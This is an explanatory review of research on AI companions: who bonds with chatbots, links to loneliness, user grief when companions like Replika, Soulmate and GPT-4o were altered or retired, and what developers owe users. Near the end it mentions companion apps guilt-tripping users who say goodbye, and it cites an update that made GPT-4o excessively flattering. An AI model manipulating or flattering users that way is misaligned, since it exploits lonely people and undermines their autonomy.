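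*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) found no sign of a general decline in the use of chatbots for social purposes among adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, who were surveyed four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in each survey between 26% and 30% of respondents had used chatbots this way, and that the average frequency of use did not change significantly. However, new users could have replaced people who stopped, and "social purposes" included asking for advice on life decisions.

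So far, the prediction that only a minority of users form bonds seems right, at least for strong bonds. We don't yet know whether most users lose interest, as predicted, because none of these studies followed an ordinary group of new users from their first week to the end of a year.

### Bonds with general assistants

There is better evidence for the second prediction, that people also bond with general assistants. In Kirk and colleagues' survey of UK adults, a third said they had used AI for company, socialising or emotional support in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily. Of these users, 68% had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

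Shi and colleagues compare the process to the way coworkers become friends. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry they are, gets a sympathetic reply and comes back the next time they are upset. The researchers cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, which found that many members had not been looking for a companion at first. They also cite company reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, which is still a large number of conversations.

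The year-long studies fit this account. People who used Character.AI heavily at first were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after the researchers controlled for users' original purpose. In Suh and colleagues' follow-up, people who had wanted AI mainly for information or learning also reported more problematic use if they had come to use it to manage their feelings.

The link Suh and colleagues found between emotional use and problematic use of AI is less impressive than it looks, because the two measures partly overlap and were bound to rise together to some extent. The researchers measured emotional use by asking whether people used AI "to manage my feelings" or to overcome difficulties, and the scale for problematic use includes turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

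General assistants may also encourage attachment more than their makers intend. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models and found that, between 2023 and 2025, models became warmer and did more to encourage a relationship with the user. In their trial, a moderately warm version produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put people off. The typical 2025 model was close to the moderately warm version.

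These results show that people confide in general assistants, but it is still unclear whether they bond with them less often than with companion apps. To find out, researchers would have to ask users of both the same questions about attachment.

### Who bonds most

Wang and colleagues at the University of Washington examined whether people's attachment style predicts how they use ChatGPT. Attachment style describes how someone behaves in close relationships with people, not how attached they are to a chatbot. People high in attachment anxiety fear abandonment and seek reassurance, while people high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness. The researchers surveyed 168 users aged 18 to 25 and analysed 19,930 messages from the 105 who provided usable chat histories.

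People with an anxious attachment style were more likely to say that ChatGPT understood them and gave them relief (a correlation of 0.40). They trusted its information more, and their messages contained more emotional words. People with an avoidant style trusted it less. Neither style predicted how many messages people sent, so a company would not notice these differences from the amount of use alone.

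Even the most anxious users mainly wanted help with homework and technical problems, which accounted for 59 of the 100 messages the researchers read from this group. Another 13 were about the users themselves, including one that read, "Can you please love me?" The vocabulary analysis covered only messages of fewer than 20 words, which excluded pasted homework but probably also some of the messages in which people confided most.

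Wang and colleagues asked only one question about dependence, which was whether people worried about relying on ChatGPT too heavily for tasks. Neither attachment style reliably predicted the answer, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that anxious people showed more dependence. The question may also miss some dependence, because a very dependent person might not worry at all.

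The household record predicts that isolated people will bond more with AI companions. An earlier study from the Stanford lab behind the Character.AI panel offers some support. As Do and colleagues summarise it, people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and this use was associated with lower well-being. The association was stronger when people used the chatbot intensively or told it a lot about themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents this as a warning to anyone considering relying on an AI companion for emotional support, but a single survey can't show whether the chatbot lowered anyone's well-being.

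Suh and colleagues' results count against a simple link between loneliness and dependence. Loneliness before the 2024 experiment had almost no correlation with problematic use a year later (0.03), but loneliness at the follow-up was correlated with it (0.29). This is not a fair test of the prediction, because many participants were already using AI when the researchers first measured their loneliness. It does show that timing matters, because if the researchers had measured loneliness only at the follow-up, they would have found a link and might have concluded that lonely people become dependent.

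Other traits may matter more. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who trusted the chatbot and found it socially attractive scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The evidence on age is mixed. Younger UK adults were more likely to have used AI for company or support, but older people reported more problematic use in Suh and colleagues' study. Only four of its participants were over 65, so it is weak evidence about retired people who live alone.

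### Does loneliness come first?

Lonely people may seek out AI companions, AI companions may make people lonelier, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the use of companions. In all three cases, companion users would be lonelier than other people, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right from a survey that finds this difference.

Following people over time helps only if researchers measure the right things in the right order. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were more involved with chatbots after a year spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. They interpret this as chatbots displacing in-person contact, but they measured that contact only in the second survey. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves abroad, and six months later she sees fewer people, talks to a chatbot more and feels worse. Her answers would fit the displacement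 account even though the friend's departure caused all three changes.

The effects were also small. One standard deviation more chatbot use at the start predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued use. Only 37% of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, mostly because the others had left the recruitment platform. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure between the two groups.

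Folk and Dunn's four surveys are better suited to the question. People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. Hedrih reports that major life events, such as a break-up or a move, did not lead to more chatbot use, which makes an explanation like the departing friend somewhat less likely.

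However, the evidence that chatbot use predicts isolation is weaker than the evidence for the reverse, because it depends on a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

A study of Reddit users by Yuan and colleagues addressed the problem with a comparison group. According to Do and colleagues, it used matching, which pairs companion users with similar people, and difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among companion users so that anything affecting everyone cancels out. Several kinds of distressed language increased among the companion users. In interviews, users also described benefits such as feeling validated and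 practising social situations. But researchers can match people only on what they can observe. If someone turns to a companion because of a divorce they have never mentioned on Reddit, matching will not account for it, and the divorce may explain the distress.

Random assignment avoids this problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The two-week break from AI assistants reduced loneliness slightly, but most people in that trial had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

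An AI companion may still bring short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to one eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's mood was better just after a conversation with a warm version than after one with a cold version. This advantage shrank over the month, and by the end the warm versions had no measurable effect on loneliness or social connection.

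The OpenAI and MIT trial also offers some evidence on whether longer use makes people lonelier or lonelier people use chatbots for longer. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. If extra time made people lonelier, the voice group should have ended up lonelier, but the revised analysis found no significant difference. A gap of less than two minutes is too small to be conclusive, and the voice could have had benefits that offset the harm. Still, the result is consistent with people who were becoming lonelier anyway choosing to talk for longer.

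The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. For most users, any harm from a few minutes a day is probably small. These trials provide much less evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours, and it would be unethical to make anyone do that for a year. Researchers could instead recruit heavy users who already want to cut down, help a randomly chosen half immediately and the rest three months later, and compare the two groups' loneliness during those three months.

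## What happened when AI companions were changed or withdrawn

When a provider changes or withdraws an AI companion, researchers can treat the event as a natural experiment and compare what users wrote before and after. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews open-access studies of dependence on AI companions and grief over losing them, but only 14 studies met its criteria. Most of the evidence of distress in these studies comes from users' posts and interviews, not from clinical measures.

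### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika lets paying users choose whether their companion is a friend, a partner or a spouse. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for everyone, without warning. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote about rejection and heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February switch back.

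*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of this event and of users' relationships with Replika. The first study recruited 101 users from Replika forums on Reddit. They rated their relationship with Replika above one with a close friend, but below one with a close family member, on closeness, support and satisfaction. The abstract says users felt closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the question was about a close friend. The sample was also unusual. More than a third of these users considered Replika their partner, and as a group they felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands.

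In the second study, 120 users imagined that Replika, a pet and several favourite products had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn Replika (64) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47), app, car, game character or voice assistant. They expected to be just as disappointed about losing their favourite app as about losing Replika, so they seem to have meant more by "mourning" than disappointment. But they were only predicting their feelings, like the owners of the talking rabbit who said they would miss it.

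The third study covers the real event. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums from January and February 2023, and used software to classify each post's mood. Before 3 February, about 25% of the posts were negative and 26% positive. Afterwards, 38% were negative and 16% positive. There was no similar shift on the same dates in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

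Two of the researchers then read 100 of the posts the software had labelled as sad. They found that 65 did express sadness and that 40 linked it to the total loss of the user's Replika, although users could still talk to the companion. This is good evidence of identity discontinuity, because these users no longer saw it as the same Replika.

The evidence of harm to mental health is weaker. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. In the same weeks, 321 posts mentioned a refund. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on chatbot relationships, reports that the rise in negative posts lasted nearly a month. But the data stop at the end of February, so they can't show when the mood recovered, or whether getting erotic role-play back in March helped.

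### When a change feels like a loss

De Freitas and colleagues argue that users mourn because they feel they have lost the original companion. To test this, they ran two experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update. In one, which analyzed 320 people, the companion either stayed the same or became cold and uninterested, and the company either let users go back to the old version or didn't.

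Mourning averaged 8 out of 100 when nothing changed and 51 when the companion became cold. The option to undo the change reduced mourning for the cold companion to 39. When nothing had changed, the same option increased mourning from 8 to 16. Perhaps people became suspicious when the company offered to undo a change they had not noticed.

The other experiment, with 302 people in the analysis, was about improvements. One group imagined that the companion had become much better at understanding language. Another imagined that the companion could now talk to over 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them, a scenario the researchers took from the film *Her*.

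| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better at language | 46 | 21 |
| In love with 600 other users | 57 | 40 |

The results only partly support the researchers' argument. People thought the companion with better language skills was noticeably less like the original, but they mourned very little. They mourned much more when the update changed what they meant to the companion. Identity discontinuity therefore seems to hurt mainly when it also damages the relationship. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that discontinuity plays a larger role, but participants rated discontinuity and mourning on the same page, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other.

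### The Soulmate shutdown

The companion app Soulmate shut down a few months after Replika's change, with about a week's notice. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the shutdown. According to Do and colleagues' summary of her work, most of these users experienced the loss as both an emotional and a technological event. They often called it a death, literally or metaphorically, and tried to recreate the companion on another service. Some users also held digital funerals, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot*.

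How people coped depended on whether they thought the companion could exist outside the app. Those who did could try to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it was bound to the app mourned its death as irreversible. AIBO owners did not have the first option, because nobody could rebuild a particular robot dog from a written description.

Banks's study describes what the loss meant to people who cared enough to write about it. Users who felt nothing had little reason to take part, so the study can't show how many of Soulmate's users cared that much.

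### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

Some people had come to think of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, as a friend or partner. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days, then retired it on 13 February 2026.

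Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both, while most did neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific posters could have shifted these percentages.

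The practical complaints came from people who had built their work around GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less creative. Those who had lost a companion wrote about grief and betrayal, and one wished for a chance to say goodbye. Many of them saw the companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For people who think this way, copying the chat history into GPT-5 does not restore the companion.

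Lai notes that, unlike after the Soulmate shutdown, few posts described moving a companion to another company's service, and suggests that users saw the companion as tied to OpenAI's system. That may be right, but people who had already switched services also had less reason to post under a hashtag demanding GPT-4o's return.

Users also complained about losing choice. Of the posts that mentioned this, 28% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they were not significantly more likely to express grief. The difference in claims about rights is partly a matter of definition, because complaining that a company took away a choice is close to claiming a right to it. Still, some of the anger was clearly about how OpenAI had treated its customers.

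The tone also varied by language in 150 posts from 8 and 9 August. The Japanese posts were mostly about loss, while the English ones contained more anger, criticism and memes. These are too few posts to show whether Japanese people mourn machines more readily, and different kinds of people may have been posting in each language.

OpenAI withdrew the same model twice, about six months apart. Comparing users' reactions to the two withdrawals could have been a good test of whether time to prepare reduces distress, but the posts Lai studied end in August 2025, so they cover only the first.

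### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by late November. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It first limited minors to two hours of conversation a day, then removed their access.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* calls the ban much needed but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Their reaction does not show that the ban was a mistake, because teenagers who depend on a companion are likely to be upset when they lose it, and any benefit would probably take longer to appear. The children in the Qrobot trial did better socially after eight weeks without their robot, but their guardians knew about the robot and often found them something else to do, which may not be true for a teenager who chatted in secret. None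 of these studies followed the users affected by the ban to see how they were doing months later, which researchers would need to know to judge it.

### How users explain an ending

*"Death" of a Chatbot* draws on posts from five Reddit communities, mostly the one for Character.AI. The researchers report over 80,000 posts about endings, but this is probably an overestimate. A language model picked out 86,551 of 307,717 posts. When the researchers read a random sample of 500, only 50 were about endings, which would imply about 31,000 in total. Their conclusions rest on the roughly 800 posts they analysed by hand.

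Many users distinguished the companion from the company and its software. One user whose companion had moved to another service wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Others described their companions as trapped behind a safety layer. Users who blamed the company tended to believe the real companion still existed, so they kept looking for ways to rescue it. Those who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to look back on the relationship and mourn it.

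People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily, even when the decision hurt. One set strict rules, including no last message and no replacement character. Another, whose companion had helped them realise they were transgender, left because they wanted to live that life offline.

Control over the ending may not itself help people recover, because someone who decides to leave may already be recovering, whereas a company's shutdown also affects people who are far from ready to stop. The paper is also inconsistent about users who have this control. Its text describes them as likely to move on, but its summary table lists repeated attempts to fix the companion as their usual response.

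### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

Case studies can't show what makes one change worse than another. Do and colleagues therefore compiled a list of 30 disruptions that occurred on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They started with 79 popular apps that people could use for companionship, looked for news of changes to them, and searched separately for services that had closed. They then sorted the disruptions into six types.

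| What the provider did | Disruptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew a service, character or model | 11 | Soulmate's shutdown |
| Limited how much users could interact or keep | 7 | Chai's limit of 14 days on visible chat history |
| Limited what users could talk about or do | 5 | ChatGPT's redirection of sensitive conversations to other models |
| Changed the underlying model | 4 | A new Character.AI model that users found repetitive |
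| Removed one way of reaching the companion | 2 | The loss of SpicyChat's iPhone app |
| Removed a feature | 1 | Replika's removal of erotic role-play |

Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the disruptions, commercial or organisational trouble for 11, and product development for five; one disruption had two of these reasons. It is hard to judge how serious a change is from its type alone. Character.AI's ban on minors, which ended open-ended chat for teenagers altogether, is in the same category as Chai's limit on old messages.

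Do and colleagues therefore also rated each disruption as high or low on four risk factors:

- Relational discontinuity is high if the change removes or severely restricts something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or a kind of conversation (22 of 30).
- Population vulnerability is high if the change directly affects a group such as children or people with mental health conditions (9 of 30).
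- Communication deficit is high if the provider did not adequately explain the change and its timing in advance (20 of 30).
- Transition-support deficit is high if the provider offered no concrete help, such as data export, continued access or a refund (22 of 30).

Relational discontinuity describes what the provider removes, whereas identity discontinuity describes what the user perceives, so a provider can assess relational discontinuity before it makes a change. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but the researchers rated relational discontinuity as low because users could still talk to the model. They rated it as high when the model was later removed.

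### Measuring the reaction on Reddit

Nineteen of the disruptions had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit to analyse. Do and colleagues collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from forums devoted to the platforms, covering the 90 days before each disruption and the 14 days after. Software flagged posts that sounded anxious, stressed, depressed, suicidal or lonely. It also scored language related to grief by how positive and emotionally intense it was.

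The researchers used an interrupted time-series model, which estimates where a trend was heading and measures how far the data then departed from it. Suppose that the share of anxious posts in a forum had been rising slowly for three months. If it jumps on the day of the disruption, the size of the jump is the immediate effect. If it then rises faster than before, or starts to fall, the difference is a change in slope. In slightly simplified notation, the main equation is:

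ηᵢₜ = αₚ + αᵢ + βᵢt + λᵢxᵢₜ + θᵢDᵢₜ + ψᵢDᵢₜt

ηᵢₜ is the expected level of, for example, anxious language for disruption *i* on day *t*, where day 0 is the day of the disruption. The starting level is αₚ, the usual level for the platform, plus αᵢ, an adjustment for that disruption. The term βᵢt continues the earlier trend. The term λᵢxᵢₜ accounts for what was happening elsewhere on Reddit at the time, using forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Dᵢₜ is 0 before the disruption and 1 from day 0 onwards, so the last two terms apply only from that day. The results are the coefficients in those terms, θᵢ for the immediate jump and ψᵢ for the daily change in slope.

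The model estimates the effects of all 19 disruptions together and lets the immediate change and the slope vary with the four risk factors. The table shows the immediate changes in the odds that the software flagged a post, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Kind of language | Change in odds | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an average disruption, compared with the earlier trend | Anxious | +10% | 0% to 21% |
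| | Suicidal | +12% | −1% to 25% |
| | Stressed | +6% | 0% to 12% |
| High relational discontinuity, compared with low | Suicidal | +46% | 10% to 91% |
| | Lonely | +35% | 3% to 77% |
| | Stressed | +12% | −1% to 28% |
| | Depressed | +10% | −1% to 21% |
| No transition support, compared with some | Lonely | +49% | 7% to 108% |
| | Depressed | +8% | −3% to 19% |

The average effects are small. If the software had flagged 20 posts in every 1,000 as suicidal before a disruption, a 12% rise in the odds would bring the number to about 22. Several intervals also include zero. Do and colleagues kept these results because their rule allows up to about 5% of the retained effects to have the wrong sign. The results are firmest for suicidal and lonely language after high relational discontinuity, and for lonely language when users had no transition support.

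The extra loneliness after disruptions without support shrank by almost 4% a day, and at that rate would have disappeared in about ten days. The extra suicidal and lonely language after high relational discontinuity did not clearly decline within the two weeks.

Poor communication had no clear immediate effect. The later worsening in depressed language was about 1.4% a day, but the interval includes zero, so there may have been no later effect either. Population vulnerability had no clear effect.

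When relational discontinuity was high, people used more intense language about grief, as one would expect, but their language was also more positive. Perhaps they were writing fondly about the companion they had lost. If so, positive language is a poor guide to how they felt.

### How far to trust these results

The way Do and colleagues selected disruptions probably makes the average effect look too large. They included a change only if users had lost the companion completely or there was a documented negative reaction, which excluded updates that bothered nobody. This affects the comparison between high and low relational discontinuity less, and may even make the difference look too small, because all the low-discontinuity changes had provoked complaints.

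The word classifiers are a bigger problem. The one for suicidal language was trained on posts from a forum where people discuss suicide, and the classifiers were about 90% accurate on average in earlier tests. If ten posts in 1,000 were truly suicidal and the software were right 90% of the time about both kinds of post, it would flag nine of the ten and 99 of the other 990, so more than nine in ten of the flagged posts would be mistakes.

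The software could flag more posts as suicidal when users write that a company has killed their companion, even if nobody is thinking of suicide. Moderators' links to suicide prevention services might also cause false flags. These errors would be most common after changes that users describe as deaths, which are also those with high relational discontinuity.

Angry users also post more. After Replika's change, posts on its forums rose from 93 a day to 374. If 100 people each post once a day on a forum and ten of them are miserable, 10% of the posts come from miserable people. If those ten start posting five times a day, the share rises to 36%, although nobody feels worse. The researchers counted posts, not people, and they rightly describe their results as changes in a community's language rather than in anyone's health.

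The results about advance notice are the hardest to interpret, because the model uses one date for each disruption and can miss distress that begins when users are warned. Do and colleagues also rate communication generously, counting Moxie's shutdown as well communicated even though Embodied could not tell families when the robot would stop working.

The result about transition support depends on very few cases, since only eight of the 30 disruptions came with any support and some of those may not be among the 19 analyzed. Providers that offer support may also have treated their users better in other ways.

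The sizes of these effects therefore deserve little confidence. The finding that relational discontinuity matters is more believable because it fits what happened with Replika and GPT-4o.

### Altered companions and the household record

Household use of pet robots and smart speakers predicted that people would bond with a particular companion and its history, so altering it could hurt as much as removing it. Good evidence now shows that alterations hurt. After Replika's companions were altered, users could still open the app, but many wrote as if someone had died.

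It is still unclear whether changing a companion hurts users as much as removing it. In the studies by De Freitas and colleagues, users rated their expected mourning at 64 out of 100 for a Replika that ceased to exist and 51 for a companion that turned cold. But the higher score came from users in Replika's online communities, and the lower one from a broader group. Do and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they gave shutdowns and severe restrictions the same high rating for relational discontinuity.

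As predicted, the #Keep4o protesters did not readily accept a blank replacement, even though OpenAI described the newer model as its most advanced. Even a replacement with the old memories did not satisfy everyone. One Reddit user expected the companions in GPT-5 to remember everything that had happened in GPT-4o but still not be "the same beings". Others transferred chat logs or descriptions to a new service and felt that the companion had come along, at least in part. Users evidently disagree about whether a companion's identity depends on its history or its manner.

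None of these researchers identified attached users before the change, so their evidence mostly leaves out those who did not notice it or noticed and did not care.

### Notice, repair and support

The household evidence also predicted that warning, repair and ritual would make a loss easier to bear. Warning reduced sadness in a small experiment, but the Reddit data do not clearly show the same effect.

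On 4 July 2026, users of Doubao, a general AI service in China, learned that the agents they had built in it would close on 15 July, and that they could save their records for some time afterwards. Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, followed 114 accounts that posted about this on the social network Weibo both before and after the closure. Before it, 20% of their posts were about saving records and 13% were about moving the agent elsewhere. The share of posts that opposed the closure or asked the company to keep the service was 43% before the closure and 44% after it.

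Accounts with more language about companionship, farewells and shared history before the closure later had more posts about saving records and rebuilding the agent. For every extra ten percentage points of such language, the odds that a later post was about rebuilding were 51% higher (interval 20% to 91%). This suggests practical help with records matters most to the people who are most attached. But Ling and Zou did not measure distress, so their results don't show whether 11 days' notice made the loss easier. They also searched for posts partly with words about saving and moving agents, which makes such posts look more common than they were.

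Repair has had more success. OpenAI's users got GPT-4o back within days, and many of Replika's users got the old behaviour back after seven weeks. As predicted, people campaigned hard when they knew the company could reverse its decision. But the possibility of repair can prolong a loss. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a user with archives of old conversations describes feeding them to a new model again and again, watching the companion "glitch, and die again", and being unable to stop. Someone with a saved chat history can always try again, whereas an AIBO owner who sent a robot dog to A-FUN eventually learned whether the repair had worked.

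Nobody has measured whether the digital funerals for Soulmate companions helped, so the evidence that rituals help is as weak as it was for AIBO. These studies also can't test the prediction that a loss is worse when the companion depends on its maker's servers, because the companions in them ran on a provider's servers. To test it, researchers would need to include people who run a companion on their own computer.

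## What developers owe users when a model is changed or retired

A company that offers an AI companion invites people to confide in the companion, but the company alone decides how long it will last. Do and colleagues call this "relational precarity". A user may talk to a companion for a year, and the provider can end the relationship in an afternoon. This imbalance is the main reason to think developers owe these users more than an ordinary software firm owes its customers.

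Developers can't owe users the same model forever. Servers cost money, and half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues studied had safety or regulatory reasons. Providers had little choice in some of them. For example, Janitor AI lost access to a model because of its supplier's terms, and SpicyChat lost its iPhone app because of app-store policies. Most proposed duties therefore concern how a company changes or ends a companion, and few have much evidence behind them.

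### Notice

Someone who knows the date of a shutdown can save old conversations, say goodbye and arrange to see a friend that weekend. Advance notice costs a company almost nothing. It reduced people's sense of loss in one small experiment, although the Reddit data showed no clear benefit.

Many companies still don't give users adequate notice. Six of the 11 complete withdrawals in Do and colleagues' list came without it, as did all five restrictions on what users could talk about or do. Chai users discovered some new limits only when they ran into them during a conversation.

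OpenAI gives ChatGPT users much less notice of a model's retirement than it gives developers, who connect their own software to its models through an API. OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT about two weeks ahead. Jin (2026) reported GPT-5.5's retirement about four weeks ahead in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*. In its developer policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster retirement.

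| Model | Notice | End | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT | By 17 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | About four weeks |
| GPT-5 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Six months |
| GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | Three months |

Developers who use GPT-4o are getting only three months' notice, and OpenAI's list gives no reason. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a poster complains of a shutdown "without required notice". In another, a poster asks the company to keep two old text-to-speech models because "familiar voices matter".

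Developers need time to test a new model and adapt their software to it. A person who has talked to GPT-4o every night also needs time to make arrangements, though nobody has measured how much. A month's notice would be a reasonable minimum for ChatGPT users, and OpenAI gave roughly that much for GPT-5.5.

Notice also gives people time to protest. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users found the news "painful" and considered the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. A company that gives no notice avoids weeks of such complaints, but this benefits the company rather than its users, who would still be upset when the model was retired.

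### Continued access to the old model

When a company runs the old model alongside the new one, people can try the replacement before they lose the old model. De Freitas and colleagues found that users expected to mourn less for a companion that had turned cold if they could switch back. Do and colleagues recommend temporary access to old models, but their data can't show that it works because they counted any concrete help as support. An export tool or a refund could equally explain why lonely language rose less after changes that came with support.

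The company has to keep computers ready for a model that few people use. In its January notice, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. But 0.1% of 500 million users would be 500,000 people. The figure understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers.

Business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after other users lost it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes how large organisations and universities can switch on some older models for a limited time, for instance to "wrap up ongoing projects". Some developers may be able to reserve computing capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

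OpenAI could therefore keep an old model running for individuals too, if they paid enough. But it would be charging lonely people extra to keep a friend, and it would earn the most from those least able to leave. Keeping the old model available for a fixed period at the normal subscription price avoids that problem, but some people will become more attached during the extra months.

### Copies of conversations

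A year of chat includes the user's own writing, and for some people it is the only diary they have kept. Inflection let users of its Pi assistant export their conversations when the company shifted to business products. Offering an export costs a company little because it already stores the text. Attached users seem to want copies, as the posts about Doubao suggest, although nobody has shown that having the records makes a loss easier.

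An exported chat history does not include the model that produced the companion's replies. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that the industry has no standard for moving a companion from one service to another. Users have to paste old chats into a new system and hope that it picks up the companion's manner. Some try repeatedly, and for them an archive may prolong the loss. Developers should therefore explain what an export cannot do. They should still offer one, because users can't recover their chats once the company has deleted them, and they don't have to open the file.

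OpenAI keeps old conversations but has a different model continue them in the same thread. After it retired GPT-4o, chats with that model defaulted to newer ones, as did custom chatbots built on it. Users who want to carry on may be glad of this. Others may feel as though someone else is writing in their diary, and OpenAI could easily let them lock a conversation so that no other model adds to it.

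### A designed farewell

*"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that no major companion platform has deliberately designed an ending, and offers four principles and some mock-ups for doing so. It draws on the dual process model of grief, in which people recover by alternating between facing their loss and attending to the rest of their lives. Under the principles, an ending should give users clear closure and help them get on with life instead of going over the loss. Companions should also mark role-play clearly as fiction and teach social skills that people can use elsewhere. One mock-up shows a companion as a small cloud with a limited lifespan, which the user knows about from the start.

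*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the older example of Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s. They died if children neglected them, and the deaths upset many owners. But some Tamagotchis that had been raised well found a partner and moved out. A story in which the companion leaves happily may be easier to accept than a death. It is still a story, though, and an adult may prefer to be told that the company is closing a server.

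Nobody has tested these designs on people who are losing a companion. The nearest evidence is that users who left by choice found closure more easily, but they may have been ready to go anyway. A short farewell would take little work to write. A limited lifespan would be much harder for a company to adopt, because it would lose a subscriber each time a companion reached the end, and users who had bonded with theirs might object fiercely.

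A farewell could also make the companion seem more alive just as it disappears. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* quotes a Replika user who worried about how his companion would cope if he could no longer talk to her, and feared she might curl up alone in a corner of her virtual space. A tearful speech from the companion would be cruel to someone like him. Companies also may not write good farewells. The same paper cites research in which popular companion apps often responded to a user's goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or offering a reason to stay.

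The safest farewell is probably an optional last conversation that the user starts. The company should tell users separately, in its own name, that the companion is software and will not suffer. Even a small firm could do this much of the "ethical sunsetting" that Cagiltay and colleagues recommend.

### Releasing the software or the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they largely determine how it behaves. If a company publishes them, anyone with powerful enough computers can run the model, so users no longer depend on the company staying in business. That would make them roughly as independent as the owners of the old AIBOs.

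OpenMoxie, the closest test so far, came out within weeks but was hard for families to install. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* illustrates the same difficulty with a 2010 story by Ted Chiang, in which the owners of digital creatures obtain the source code they need. By then only about 20 owners are left, and they can't afford the programmers to make it work. Releasing a large model would help most users only if another firm offered to run it for them.

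Releasing a model's weights could cost the developer an enormous amount, because they are among a leading company's most valuable assets and competitors could study them. In a bankruptcy, creditors will want to sell them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* therefore suggests a contractual obligation to publish the code, or insurance that pays for the servers, which a company would have to arrange while it was still solvent.

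Releasing a model for people to download is also irreversible. If a model turns out to encourage delusions, a developer that hosts it can switch it off, but nobody can recall copies from thousands of computers. It is therefore reasonable to require release from a small companion company whose model is already widely available, but not when a model was withdrawn because it was dangerous.

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, but not to publishing them. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed, without promising to act on them.

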